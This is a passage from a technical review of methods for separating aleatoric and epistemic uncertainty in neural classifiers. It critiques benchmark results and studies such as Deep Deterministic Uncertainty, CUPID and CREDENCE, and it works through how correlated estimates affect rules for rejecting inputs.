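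Even if two estimates are correlated, each could still be the better one for its own task. The benchmark's novelty task mixed equal numbers of ordinary photographs and photographs corrupted by, for example, noise or compression. None showed an unseen class. A corrupted photograph of a cow still shows a cow, so it is right to accept the prediction "cow", whereas any prediction for the screwdriver would be wrong. Heavy corruption can also make the label itself doubtful, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The task therefore does not test the detection of unseen classes, and it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

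The main test used the second of five levels of damage, which cut accuracy on ImageNet by 27%. The best detector was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. But Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on images with this same level of damage. At the third level, shallow and deep ensembles overtook it, and at the fourth and fifth it did worse than an ordinary network. The worst detector at the second level, with an AUROC of 0.675, was also based on the density of internal representations, so measuring distance from the training data did not guarantee good detection.

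For each method, these results use the best of up to fourteen ways of turning its output into a score. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two terms of the entropy decomposition directly, the aleatoric estimate almost always detected corrupted ImageNet photographs better than the epistemic one. The shallow ensemble had been the best detector among the twelve distributional methods, but with the epistemic term it only matched an ordinary network.

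The reference value for true aleatoric uncertainty was the entropy of the labels that several people gave each photograph. On ImageNet, the scores of almost all methods had rank correlations of between 0.37 and 0.46 with this entropy. No method could reach 1, because the annotators agreed completely on many photographs, which therefore tied, but the scores were still far from a precise measure of ambiguity. The epistemic estimates also did well on this task, although in theory they should not respond to ambiguity at all. Only the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to the entropy.

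The methods differed less at detecting errors. Most had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. The two evidential methods were much better, even when the test set included corrupted photographs, but their classifiers made more errors. The benchmark's abstention task accounts for this by averaging the accuracy on accepted inputs over all levels of coverage. On that task, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, most within 0.03 of each other. Only a few beat the ordinary network, and the evidential methods lost their advantage. The choice of method mattered little for a user who only rejects errors on familiar photographs.

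The Mahalanobis score got better at detecting errors once the pool included corrupted inputs, because models also misclassify those inputs more often. For the other methods, error detection on ImageNet hardly got worse as the corruption became more severe, even when accuracy fell below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it got worse along with accuracy. The methods also ranked differently on the two datasets. The rank correlation was 0.5 or less on nine of the thirteen tasks, including 0.37 for detecting corrupted images and 0.08 for matching human disagreement. The method that performs best on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor choice for a larger problem.

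### Whether the photographs force the correlation

A high correlation between two estimates is a defect only if the true quantities are less correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, which gives a network less to learn from where the labels are in doubt. They give two arguments that this imbalance cannot explain correlations of 0.78 or more.

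In the first, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of the annotators' labels and kept each model's own epistemic estimate. The rank correlation between label entropy and the epistemic estimate was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They treat these figures as the correlation that the data make inevitable.

But only one side of this comparison is a reference value. The other is still an estimate, and errors in it lower the correlation. Write A and E for the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, a and e for their estimates, and r for a correlation. If the errors in e are unrelated to A and E, then

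r(A, e) = r(A, E) × r(e, E).

If the true correlation were 0.9 but the epistemic estimates correlated at only 0.5 with the true epistemic uncertainty, the observed correlation would be 0.45. So the true correlation could be higher than the observed one unless the epistemic estimates are very good.

Their second argument is that less correlated scores exist. The Mahalanobis score and the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction had a rank correlation of only 0.15 on ImageNet. This proves that two scores for the same photographs need not be strongly correlated, but not that they measure the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, since a random number would also have a correlation of about zero with the entropy. The Mahalanobis score is more useful than a random number because it detected the corruption it was tuned on, but its failure on heavier damage suggests that it detects one kind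 of novelty rather than the limits of the network's knowledge.

### Changing one source of uncertainty at a time

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct objection to judging estimates by their correlation. It defines disentanglement by two requirements, consistency and orthogonality. Consistency means that each estimate rises with the true uncertainty it is meant to measure. Orthogonality means that neither estimate responds to the other kind of uncertainty when the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are unrelated.

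Consistency alone is not enough. Suppose a method returns the total, A + E, for both estimates. The covariance of the first estimate with A is

Cov(A + E, A) = Var(A) + Cov(A, E),

which is positive unless A and E are strongly negatively related. The same holds for the second estimate and E. The method satisfies both consistency requirements without separating anything.

A high correlation between the estimates is not proof of failure either. Suppose each estimate is perfectly separated apart from random noise, so that a = αA + noise and e = βE + noise, with α and β positive. If the noise terms are independent of everything else, then

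Cov(a, e) = αβ Cov(A, E).

The estimates must be correlated whenever the true quantities are, so De Jong and colleagues conclude that the correlation is an invalid measure of disentanglement.

That goes slightly too far, because the same model also limits how strongly the estimates can be correlated. The noise makes each estimate more variable without adding to their covariance, so the correlation between a and e can be no higher than the correlation between A and E. If it is higher, then at least one estimate responds to the wrong source of uncertainty or the two share errors. The correlation between the estimates is therefore informative once we know the correlation between A and E, which is usually not zero.

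De Jong and colleagues avoid needing this value by changing each source separately. To change the epistemic uncertainty, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. To change the aleatoric uncertainty, they randomly swapped the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training examples. In each experiment they used the fall in accuracy as a measure of how far the true uncertainty had risen, and correlated it with the average of each estimate. Their disentanglement error is

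¼ ( |r(a, A) − 1| + |r(e, E) − 1| + |r(a, E)| + |r(e, A)| ),

where the correlations with A come from the label-noise experiment and those with E from the dataset-size experiment. A perfect method scores 0. A method that returned the total for both estimates would have four correlations of 1, so it would get the first two terms right and the last two completely wrong, and would score 0.5.

They tested the entropy decomposition and the Gaussian-logit method with four ways of producing the members: deep ensembles, dropout, DropConnect, and Flipout. DropConnect switches off individual connections instead of whole units, and Flipout draws a layer's parameters from a learned distribution. The table shows the average errors over two image datasets, a small dataset of wine measurements, and recordings of brain activity.

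| Members | Gaussian logits | Entropy decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DropConnect | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Flipout | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The Gaussian-logit method did no better than returning the total uncertainty as both estimates. The entropy decomposition did better in every row, though the margin was small for dropout and DropConnect. De Jong and colleagues name deep ensembles as the best method, although Flipout had a lower average error in their results.

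Most of the remaining error came from a lack of orthogonality, meaning that each estimate also varied with the source of error the other was supposed to track. For a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, the entropy decomposition's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy lost through lack of data and 0.31 with the accuracy lost through label noise. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.93 with the loss from label noise, as it should, but its correlation with the loss from lack of data was −0.90 when it should have been 0.

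The minus sign means that the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wimmer and colleagues, the estimate fell by 93%. In the experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues, a deep ensemble's average aleatoric estimate also fell, from 0.235 with a tenth of CIFAR-10 to 0.084 with all of it. The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues made more passes through the smaller training sets, and a network trained many times on the same few photographs can become almost fully confident in every prediction. On a toy problem where they kept the number of passes fixed, the networks trained on little data underfitted and gave higher aleatoric estimates. The size and even the direction of the error in the aleatoric estimate may therefore depend on the length of training.

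The label-noise experiment also assumes that noisier labels leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged, which holds better for some measures than for others. In the earlier counting example, 98 photographs of cows and none of camels would give Dirichlet parameters of (99, 1), while 49 of each gave (50, 50). The amount of data is the same, and the mutual information is similar (0.004 and 0.005). But the variance of the probability of "cow" is 25 times as large in the second case, because a probability near 0.5 is harder to estimate than one near 1. If we measure epistemic uncertainty by variance, a correct estimate should rise with label noise, but that rise would be a fault under this test.

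### Results on ImageNet and for pretrained networks

Training many ensembles on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so de Jong and colleagues used three networks per ensemble, four dataset sizes and four levels of label noise, and ran each configuration once. They compared the entropy decomposition with two alternatives, one that measures epistemic uncertainty by the average divergence between pairs of ensemble members and one that uses the variance between members. The table gives the four terms of the error, each of which is ideally 0.

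| Error term | Entropy | Pairwise divergence | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate misses label noise | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Epistemic estimate misses lack of data | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Aleatoric estimate follows lack of data | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Epistemic estimate follows label noise | 0.015 | 0.687 | 0.635 |
| Average | 0.248 | 0.419 | 0.407 |

By this test, the entropy decomposition's epistemic estimate is almost perfect, and nearly all the error comes from its aleatoric estimate, which also responds to the amount of data. A single correlation between the two estimates would not locate the error as precisely. The counting example could explain why the variance measure followed label noise, but not why the pairwise divergence did.

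The near-perfect result needs more support, since each correlation is calculated from four points. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation calculated from four points is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A correlation near zero can also miss a curved relationship. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, the epistemic estimate stayed fairly steady and then dropped when all the labels were random.

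Pretraining made the separation worse. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and used them as an ensemble. Its disentanglement error was 0.55, against 0.33 for an ensemble trained from scratch. The members disagreed very little, and each estimate responded to the source of uncertainty it was not meant to measure, with a correlation of at least 0.9. This matters because engineers often start from pretrained networks, as Mucsányi and colleagues did on ImageNet. But pretraining cannot be the main reason for the correlations in the 2024 benchmark, because they were mostly even higher for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

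The error also depends on settings such as the dropout rate, which is the share of units that dropout switches off. When de Jong and colleagues varied this rate on CIFAR-10, the error was lowest at 60%. Accuracy hardly changed up to 50% but fell above that, so they suggest 50% as a compromise for that network.

De Jong and colleagues acknowledge a larger obstacle to applying these results to rejection. Their experiments track the average estimates over a whole test set, but a rejection rule has to rank individual inputs. Suppose two photographs have aleatoric estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 and epistemic estimates of 0.05 and 0.15, and that adding label noise raises the aleatoric estimates to 0.3 and 0.5 but leaves the epistemic ones unchanged. The epistemic estimate passes the orthogonality test because its average did not change. Yet both estimates rank the second photograph above the first, before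 and after the noise is added, so a rule based on either estimate would reject the photographs in the same order. The disentanglement error can therefore be low even when the rank correlation between the two estimates is 1.

De Jong and colleagues ran one test on individual inputs, using unseen classes. They removed each class from training in turn and measured how well each estimate distinguished its examples from those of the classes kept in training. They expected the aleatoric estimate to have an AUROC near 0.5, because a network can't learn how ambiguous a class is without seeing it. These are the results for the entropy decomposition, averaged over the four datasets.

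| Members | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| DropConnect | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Flipout | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The aleatoric estimate was at least as good as the epistemic one in every row. This extends the earlier finding for corrupted photographs to inputs from classes the networks had not seen, such as the screwdriver. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the networks' internal representations place unseen classes in the same regions as known ones, which would make any method that relies on those representations fail. They left this test out of their error measure because it did not distinguish the two estimates, but that failure is important to someone choosing a rejection rule.

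### How strongly the true quantities are correlated

Datasets with many labels per photograph make it possible to estimate the true correlation. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. They treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability, and calculated the Bayes risk and the regret for each photograph. The correlation between the two was 0.87. On eight other datasets, with images of subjects such as plankton and tree species, it was at most 0.62.

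A perfect pair of estimates on CIFAR-10 would therefore also be highly correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 or more for most methods, which is not far above the 0.87. The two studies also used different networks, so the gap is weak evidence that the estimates are faulty.

The figure of 0.87 seems to contradict the supposedly inevitable correlation of at most 0.45, or 0.39 on CIFAR-10. Both studies took the true ambiguity from people's labels, but Mucsányi and colleagues compared it with the disagreement among a model's members, while Paplhám and colleagues compared it with the regret, which includes mistakes that all the members share.

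Suppose that 60% of people label a blurred photograph "cow" and 40% label it "camel", while everyone labels a clear one "cow". Suppose also that every member of an ensemble gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 for both. The disagreement is then zero for both photographs, but the regret under the log loss is 0.01 for the clear one and 1.18 for the blurred one, because the ensemble is far too confident about the blurred one. Over many such photographs, regret would rise with ambiguity while disagreement stayed at zero. Classifiers that learn from one label per photograph are prone to this mistake because a single label doesn't show whether other people would have chosen differently.

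The results of Paplhám and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the networks' true log loss, so most of the loss came from the networks rather than from disagreement among people. On the other datasets, training networks on the full distribution of people's labels instead of one label per image reduced regret's median share of the loss from 59% to 37%. It also reduced the median correlation between the true total risk and the regret from 0.95 to 0.76. On one dataset of tree photographs, that correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.52. The correlation between the true quantities therefore depends on the training as well as on the images.

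Figures in an appendix to the 2024 benchmark help to reconcile the two studies. The second decomposition that Mucsányi and colleagues tested also has a bias term, which they measured against the annotators' labels. With the log loss, this term is almost the same as the regret in the cow example. On CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with the true ambiguity was above 0.59 for every method, and Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that there may be a fundamental limit to separating the two on that dataset. On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.52.

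The source of the correlation between the two estimates seems to differ between the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the photographs and the usual training could account for much of it. On ImageNet, the estimates have a correlation of at least 0.78 with each other, while even the measure that includes shared mistakes has a correlation of only about 0.5 with ambiguity. This gap supports the conclusion of Mucsányi and colleagues that the decomposition itself adds correlation, part of which may come from the structural coupling between the two terms. Noisy labels and ties probably make the 0.5 somewhat too low, but they would have to lower it a great deal to explain the whole gap.

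On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best uncertainty score for most methods had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the bias, about twice its correlation with human ambiguity. A single score can therefore reflect much of a network's avoidable error without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Datasets with known answers

Human labels are an imperfect reference because annotators may disagree either when a picture is ambiguous or when they do not know the difference between two species. De Jong and colleagues reject such labels as a test of disentanglement for this reason. An artificial dataset avoids the problem because its creators know how they generated the answers.

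Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built thirteen such datasets. They took the inputs from real tables and generated the target values by applying random functions to them and adding noise. Because they chose how to generate the functions, they could also work out which ones remained plausible given the training data. They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as its excess loss averaged over those plausible functions.

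Under squared loss, this average is the variance of the plausible answers plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and their mean. Suppose the plausible answers for one input are 10 and 14, with equal probability. Their mean is 12 and their variance is 4. If the model predicts 15, the squared distance is 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 13. If every member of an ensemble predicts 15, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero.

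Paplhám and colleagues measure regret against a single true function. That regret would be 25 if the true answer is 10 and 1 if it is 14. Wizgall and colleagues object that this regret can be small by luck. A model that predicts 14 has no regret if 14 happens to be right, even though its data could not rule out 10. The objection is fair if the estimate is meant to describe what the model can know. It matters less for judging a rejection rule after the fact, because accepting a lucky prediction does no harm.

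Of the 17 methods evaluated against these reference values, two based on Gaussian processes, which model a distribution over whole functions, came closest. Most of the others followed the variance of the plausible answers more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they missed the part that comes from the model's bias. The tasks were all regression, so the ranking of methods may not hold for image classifiers, but the kind of failure matches the cow example, where every member made the same mistake.

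In this work, Mucsányi and his co-authors criticise benchmarks, including his own from 2024, for relying on novelty detection and on correlations between estimates. They accept such tests when the goal is novelty detection. But they argue that success on them does not show that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is correct, and that even a perfect estimate might fail them.

### What the correlation means for a rejection rule

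If the rank correlation is exactly 1, adding the two estimates ranks inputs in the same order as using either one alone. Some methods have correlations above 0.99, so their second estimate can hardly change which inputs the rule rejects.

Two uncertainty estimates can disagree about which inputs to reject more often than their correlation seems to suggest. Suppose two scores are jointly normal, and two rules each reject the 10% of inputs with the highest values of a different score. The rules share about 75% of their rejections if the rank correlation is 0.93, but only about 55% if it is 0.78. We can't determine from the correlation whether the rejections they don't share catch different kinds of failure or just reflect noise.

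The two estimates can be strongly correlated even when the epistemic estimate detects novel inputs perfectly. Suppose a pool contains 990 familiar photographs and ten of screwdrivers, which are new to the model. Both estimates rank the familiar photographs in the same order, but the epistemic estimate ranks the screwdrivers as the most uncertain inputs and the aleatoric estimate ranks them as the least. The rank correlation is still 0.94, because the screwdrivers are only 1% of the pool. A rule that used only the aleatoric estimate would accept all ten screwdrivers.

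This example shows what is possible, but measurements suggest that current methods do not behave this way. If they did, the aleatoric estimate would have an AUROC of 0 for detecting unseen classes. De Jong and colleagues found averages of about 0.7, at least as high as the epistemic estimate's, and Mucsányi and colleagues found the same pattern for corrupted photographs. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation against relying on the epistemic estimate to detect novelty, because they test the estimates on the inputs the rule is supposed to reject.

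## Measuring ambiguity and novelty with separate parts of the model

The entropy decomposition computes both estimates from the same predictions, so a change in the predictions usually changes both. Some researchers avoid this by measuring ambiguity from the label probabilities and novelty from another part of the network. Scores from different sources can be weakly correlated, as the Mahalanobis score and an ordinary network's entropy were in the 2024 benchmark. But the Mahalanobis score was also the worst at rejecting errors, so low correlation alone does not ensure better rejection.

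### Fitting a density to the features

Before a network computes label probabilities, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses these features to measure how common similar images were in training. The method has four steps.

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, but constrain its layers so that images that differ also have different features.
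2. Run the training images through the finished network once and compute the mean and covariance of the features for each class. These define one Gaussian distribution per class.
3. For a new image, add up the densities of all the Gaussians at its features, weighting each by its class's share of the training data. A low density marks the image as novel.
4. If the density is high, compute the entropy of the label probabilities. A high entropy marks the image as ambiguous.

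The method needs only one network and no novel examples. Posterior networks derive the label probabilities from a density, whereas this method fits its density after training and leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues check the density first because they regard ambiguity as undefined for an image that could never occur in the training distribution.

Suppose there is only one feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −2 for cows and 2 for camels. If the two animals are equally common, the method gives these results.

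| Photograph | Feature | Density | Probability of "cow" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cow | −2 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | 0.003 |
| Blurred animal | 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Unusually tall camel | 6 | 0.00007 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Screwdriver | 8 | 0.000000003 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A rule that rejects any input with density below 0.001 or entropy above 0.5 accepts the cow and rejects the blurred animal as ambiguous. It rejects the screwdriver as novel, even though the classifier is almost certain it is a camel. But it also rejects the tall camel, which the classifier labels correctly despite its rarity. Lowering the density threshold would make the rule accept the tall camel, but also any screwdriver whose feature happened to be 6. We would need the density ratio to choose the threshold well.

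### The experiment with ambiguous digits

Standard datasets contain few ambiguous images, so a score that doesn't separate ambiguity from novelty can still do well on them. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore created Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to the usual handwritten ones. They trained three networks on it and used pictures of clothing as novel inputs.

The entropy of the label probabilities separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. On clothing it could take any value, and the same picture could have high entropy in one network and low entropy in another trained on the same data. In the network with constrained layers, a ResNet-18, the density separated the clothing from the digits but not the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. A rejection rule therefore needs both scores here, because each missed what the other detected.

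In a second check, they trained the constrained network on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. The density of the test digits rose with more data, while the entropy stayed about the same. The stable entropy is closer to the intended behaviour than the ensemble result of Wimmer and colleagues, where the aleatoric estimate fell sharply. The rise in density is harder to interpret, because each network's feature space has its own scale.

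The results on photographs are good but less striking. The first version of the work, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), compares several scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROCs for novelty detection, averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
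| Single network, feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, total uncertainty | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of five, epistemic estimate | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Density scored 0.02 to 0.035 higher than entropy and roughly matched an ensemble that takes five times the computation. But these tests measured only how well each method detects novelty. The ensemble made about 15% fewer errors on familiar photographs, which would give it an advantage on a risk-coverage curve.

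Density lost its advantage on the 2024 benchmark, where Deep Deterministic Uncertainty came last at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs. One possible reason is that ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, too few to determine a full covariance matrix for each class over the 2,048 features of the benchmark's ResNet-50. The kind of novelty may also matter, since Mukhoti and colleagues report that the method performs on a par with ensembles when the novel photographs show objects from outside ImageNet's classes.

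### Feature collapse

The two other networks in the digit experiment, a LeNet and a VGG-16, had no constraints on their layers. Their densities for clothing overlapped with those for digits, so the method failed. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse, in which a network gives novel inputs the same features as familiar ones.

Collapse can happen because training rewards only the features that help tell the known labels apart. Suppose a network learns to separate camels from cows by looking only for a hump. A screwdriver has no hump, so the network places it among the cows. In the table above, its feature would be −2 instead of 8, its density 0.20 and its entropy 0.003, the same as for a clear cow. Both scores then fail, and no choice of thresholds can reject the screwdriver without also rejecting clear cows. De Jong and colleagues suspected the same problem when their epistemic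 estimates missed unseen classes.

The constraints in the first step are meant to prevent this. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation limits how much the layer itself can stretch the distance between two inputs. If that limit is a factor c below 1, and two inputs start a distance d apart, then

(1 − c)d ≤ distance after the layer ≤ (1 + c)d.

The lower bound prevents different inputs from having identical features, but it weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, one layer preserves at least half of the distance between two inputs, but after ten layers the guaranteed minimum is less than a thousandth of it. The bound also concerns pixel distance between images, which is a poor measure of whether they show the same kind of object. The constraint therefore makes total collapse less likely but doesn't ensure that a screwdriver's features are far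 from those of the cows. The digit experiment is only weak evidence for the constraint, because the three networks also differ in other parts of their design.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, designed an earlier method to reject novel inputs in one pass. It scores an input by its distance from the centre of the nearest class, and it penalises the network's gradients to keep changes in the input detectable. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous input lies between two centres, so it can seem far from both and look novel. This confusion matters only if a rejection must also come with a reason.

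### Adding two outputs to a trained classifier

*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) leaves an existing classifier unchanged and attaches a small module to one of its layers. The module has two branches, which share some parameters but learn from different targets.

The epistemic branch alters the classifier's features and passes them through the remaining layers. It learns to change the features as much as possible without changing the prediction. The epistemic estimate is how much the prediction changes anyway. The branch learns only from familiar inputs, so its alterations should barely affect predictions on those inputs and affect them more on unfamiliar ones.

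The aleatoric branch outputs a variance v for each label. Let r be the squared difference between the label, coded as 1 or 0, and the prediction made from the altered features. The loss is

r/(2v) + (log v)/2,

and over many similar inputs its average is lowest when v equals the average of r. Consider a kind of blurred photograph that shows a cow 60% of the time, and a classifier that always gives "cow" a probability of 0.99. The average squared error is 0.392, of which 0.24 comes from the ambiguity and 0.152 from the classifier's overconfidence. So the "aleatoric" branch learns something closer to the total expected loss, T, under the Brier loss. This may be useful for rejecting errors, but it does not isolate ambiguity.

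Xu and Fan tested each branch separately on medical images. The first two rows of the table show AUROCs for detecting errors. The last three show AUROCs for detecting novel inputs with a classifier trained to find glaucoma in photographs of the retina. PAPILA and ACRIMA are also collections of retinal photographs for glaucoma detection, but with different colours or cropping.

| Test | Aleatoric branch | Epistemic branch | Dropout |
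|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, glaucoma | 0.870 | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| Errors, skin lesions | 0.769 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| Novelty, PAPILA | 0.379 | 0.877 | 0.733 |
| Novelty, ACRIMA | 0.717 | 0.978 | 0.869 |
| Novelty, CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.898 | 0.887 |

The branches carry different information. On PAPILA, the aleatoric branch usually ranked the novel photographs as less uncertain than the familiar ones, while the epistemic branch usually did the opposite. But neither branch measures only what it is supposed to. The epistemic branch detected errors on skin lesions better than the aleatoric branch did, while the aleatoric branch was better at detecting everyday photographs from CIFAR-10.

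Xu and Fan conclude that aleatoric uncertainty dominates in the glaucoma classifier and epistemic uncertainty in the skin-lesion classifier. They infer this from which branch worked better on each task, so the argument is circular without an independent measure of either uncertainty. On the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, the better branch scored 0.018 on glaucoma and 0.047 on skin lesions, and the other branch scored 0.034 and 0.067. Rate-in, an existing adaptive form of dropout, scored 0.024 and 0.048. A user who picked the wrong branch would have done worse than with Rate-in, and one who picked the right branch would have gained almost nothing on skin lesions.

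The novelty results do not show whether a rule should reject the photographs from PAPILA. A reddish photograph still shows an eye with or without glaucoma, and the classifier may diagnose it correctly.

When Xu and Fan removed the reward for changing the features, the epistemic branch's AUROC on PAPILA fell only from 0.877 to 0.839, which suggests that most of its ability came from the module's failure to preserve predictions on unfamiliar images. When they trained the epistemic branch alone, its AUROC fell to 0.771, so sharing parameters with the other branch seems to have helped.

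### Learning ambiguity from several human labels

Another group of designs keeps the two signals further apart and trains one of them on human disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts people can understand and then predicts the label from them. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be food quality, service, ambiance and noise level, and the label is the overall sentiment.

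CREDENCE puts five small prediction heads on top of a frozen language model. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities for a concept form an interval. This interval is a simple credal set, meaning a set of probabilities that all remain plausible. The variance among the heads is the epistemic estimate. A separate head estimates aleatoric uncertainty by predicting disagreement among the people who annotated the reviews.

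On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, CREDENCE's aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown" for a concept, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. But only CREDENCE had learned from the annotators' answers, and without the separate head its correlation was also 0.356. A version that learned a variance from ordinary labels reached 0.523, so more than half of the improvement depended on having several human labels per review.

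The share of "unknown" answers is also a doubtful measure of ambiguity. If a review never mentions noise, all the annotators may answer "unknown", making the share 100% even though they agree. The high correlation may therefore partly reflect the easier task of recognising which topics a review leaves out.

The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.287 with errors, against 0.189 for a similar ensemble without the separate aleatoric head. When one of the two variables is simply right or wrong, we can convert a rank correlation ρ into an AUROC with

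AUROC = 0.5 + ρ/√(12p(1 − p)),

where p is the error rate. For CREDENCE this gives about 0.68, and for the ensemble 0.62. That is an improvement, but removing the aleatoric head left the correlation with errors at 0.285, so the second signal did not cause it.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues also divided the reviews at the median of each estimate and reported the accuracy in each of the four groups.

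| | Low aleatoric | High aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| High epistemic | 56.6% | 65.3% |

In both rows, accuracy was higher where the aleatoric estimate was higher. A rule that rejects a review when either estimate is high accepts only the first group, with an accuracy of 78.8%. A rule that ignores the aleatoric estimate accepts the whole first row, so it has higher coverage and accuracy. The aleatoric signal may still identify reviews that people would interpret differently, which is why the paper recommends having a person check them. But using it as an extra reason to reject is harmful if the aim is to reduce errors.

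### Removing the correlation between the two outputs

A later design trains both signals directly. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) again uses a frozen language model with a concept bottleneck. One head estimates epistemic uncertainty by learning to predict the size of the model's error on each concept. The other estimates aleatoric uncertainty by learning to predict the entropy of the annotators' labels. The heads share no parameters, and each takes its own projection of the features as input.

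The paper proves that training one head then has no direct effect on the other, and measurements during training confirmed this. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues acknowledge that the two heads' outputs may still be correlated, because their targets may be correlated.

They compared the design with other methods on three sets of annotated text and two sets of questions with several valid answers, MAQA* and AmbigQA*. The true ambiguity of each question was calculated from how often each answer appears alongside the question's keywords in large collections of text.

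| Dataset | Correlation, ensemble | Correlation, separate heads | Error AUROC, ensemble | Error AUROC, separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HateXplain | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GoEmotions | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| MAQA* | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| AmbigQA* | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With separate heads instead of the ensemble, the aleatoric estimate's correlation with ambiguity also rose from 0.41 to 0.74 on CEBaB and from 0.25 to 0.45 on MAQA*. On the most ambiguous MAQA* questions, the ensemble's error detection fell to 0.53, almost chance, while the separate heads still reached 0.65.

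Low correlation accompanied better error detection here, but it probably wasn't the cause. The epistemic head learned from the model's own errors, which gave it an advantage over an ensemble whether or not the model had a second head. Its target is also a poor match for epistemic uncertainty. If a model correctly gives an ambiguous concept a probability of 0.6, its average error is 0.48, and no amount of training could reduce it. A head that learned this target perfectly would therefore respond to ambiguity, and its output would usually correlate with the aleatoric estimate.

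The low correlations in the table also depended on a penalty that directly discourages correlation between the two outputs. Without it, the correlation on CEBaB ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, still far below the ensemble's. But in the default run without the penalty, the epistemic estimate's correlation with errors was only 0.018, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.51. The model's accuracy was also 59% instead of 82%, so the penalty cannot have been the only difference between the runs.

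The most revealing test removed both the penalty and the separate projections. On MAQA*, the correlation between the two estimates rose from 0.07 to 0.85, but the aleatoric estimate's correlation with true ambiguity also rose, from 0.45 to 0.91. Both correlations rose by less on AmbigQA*. Accuracy did not fall on either dataset.

The evidence that the epistemic estimate responds to the amount of training data is also weak. As the training set grew from a quarter of CEBaB to all of it, the average size of a training gradient fell from 0.687 to 0.646. This describes how the head learned, but the estimate itself may not have fallen. None of the experiments included novel inputs, for which the epistemic head has no target.

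Training on human disagreement is also difficult in practice because measuring disagreement takes several labels per input. If 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another, the true entropy is 0.673. With five annotators, the measured entropy averages 0.56, and it is zero 9% of the time because all five agree. With one annotator, it is always zero. Most datasets have one label per input, so engineers would have to pay for several more before they could train such a head.

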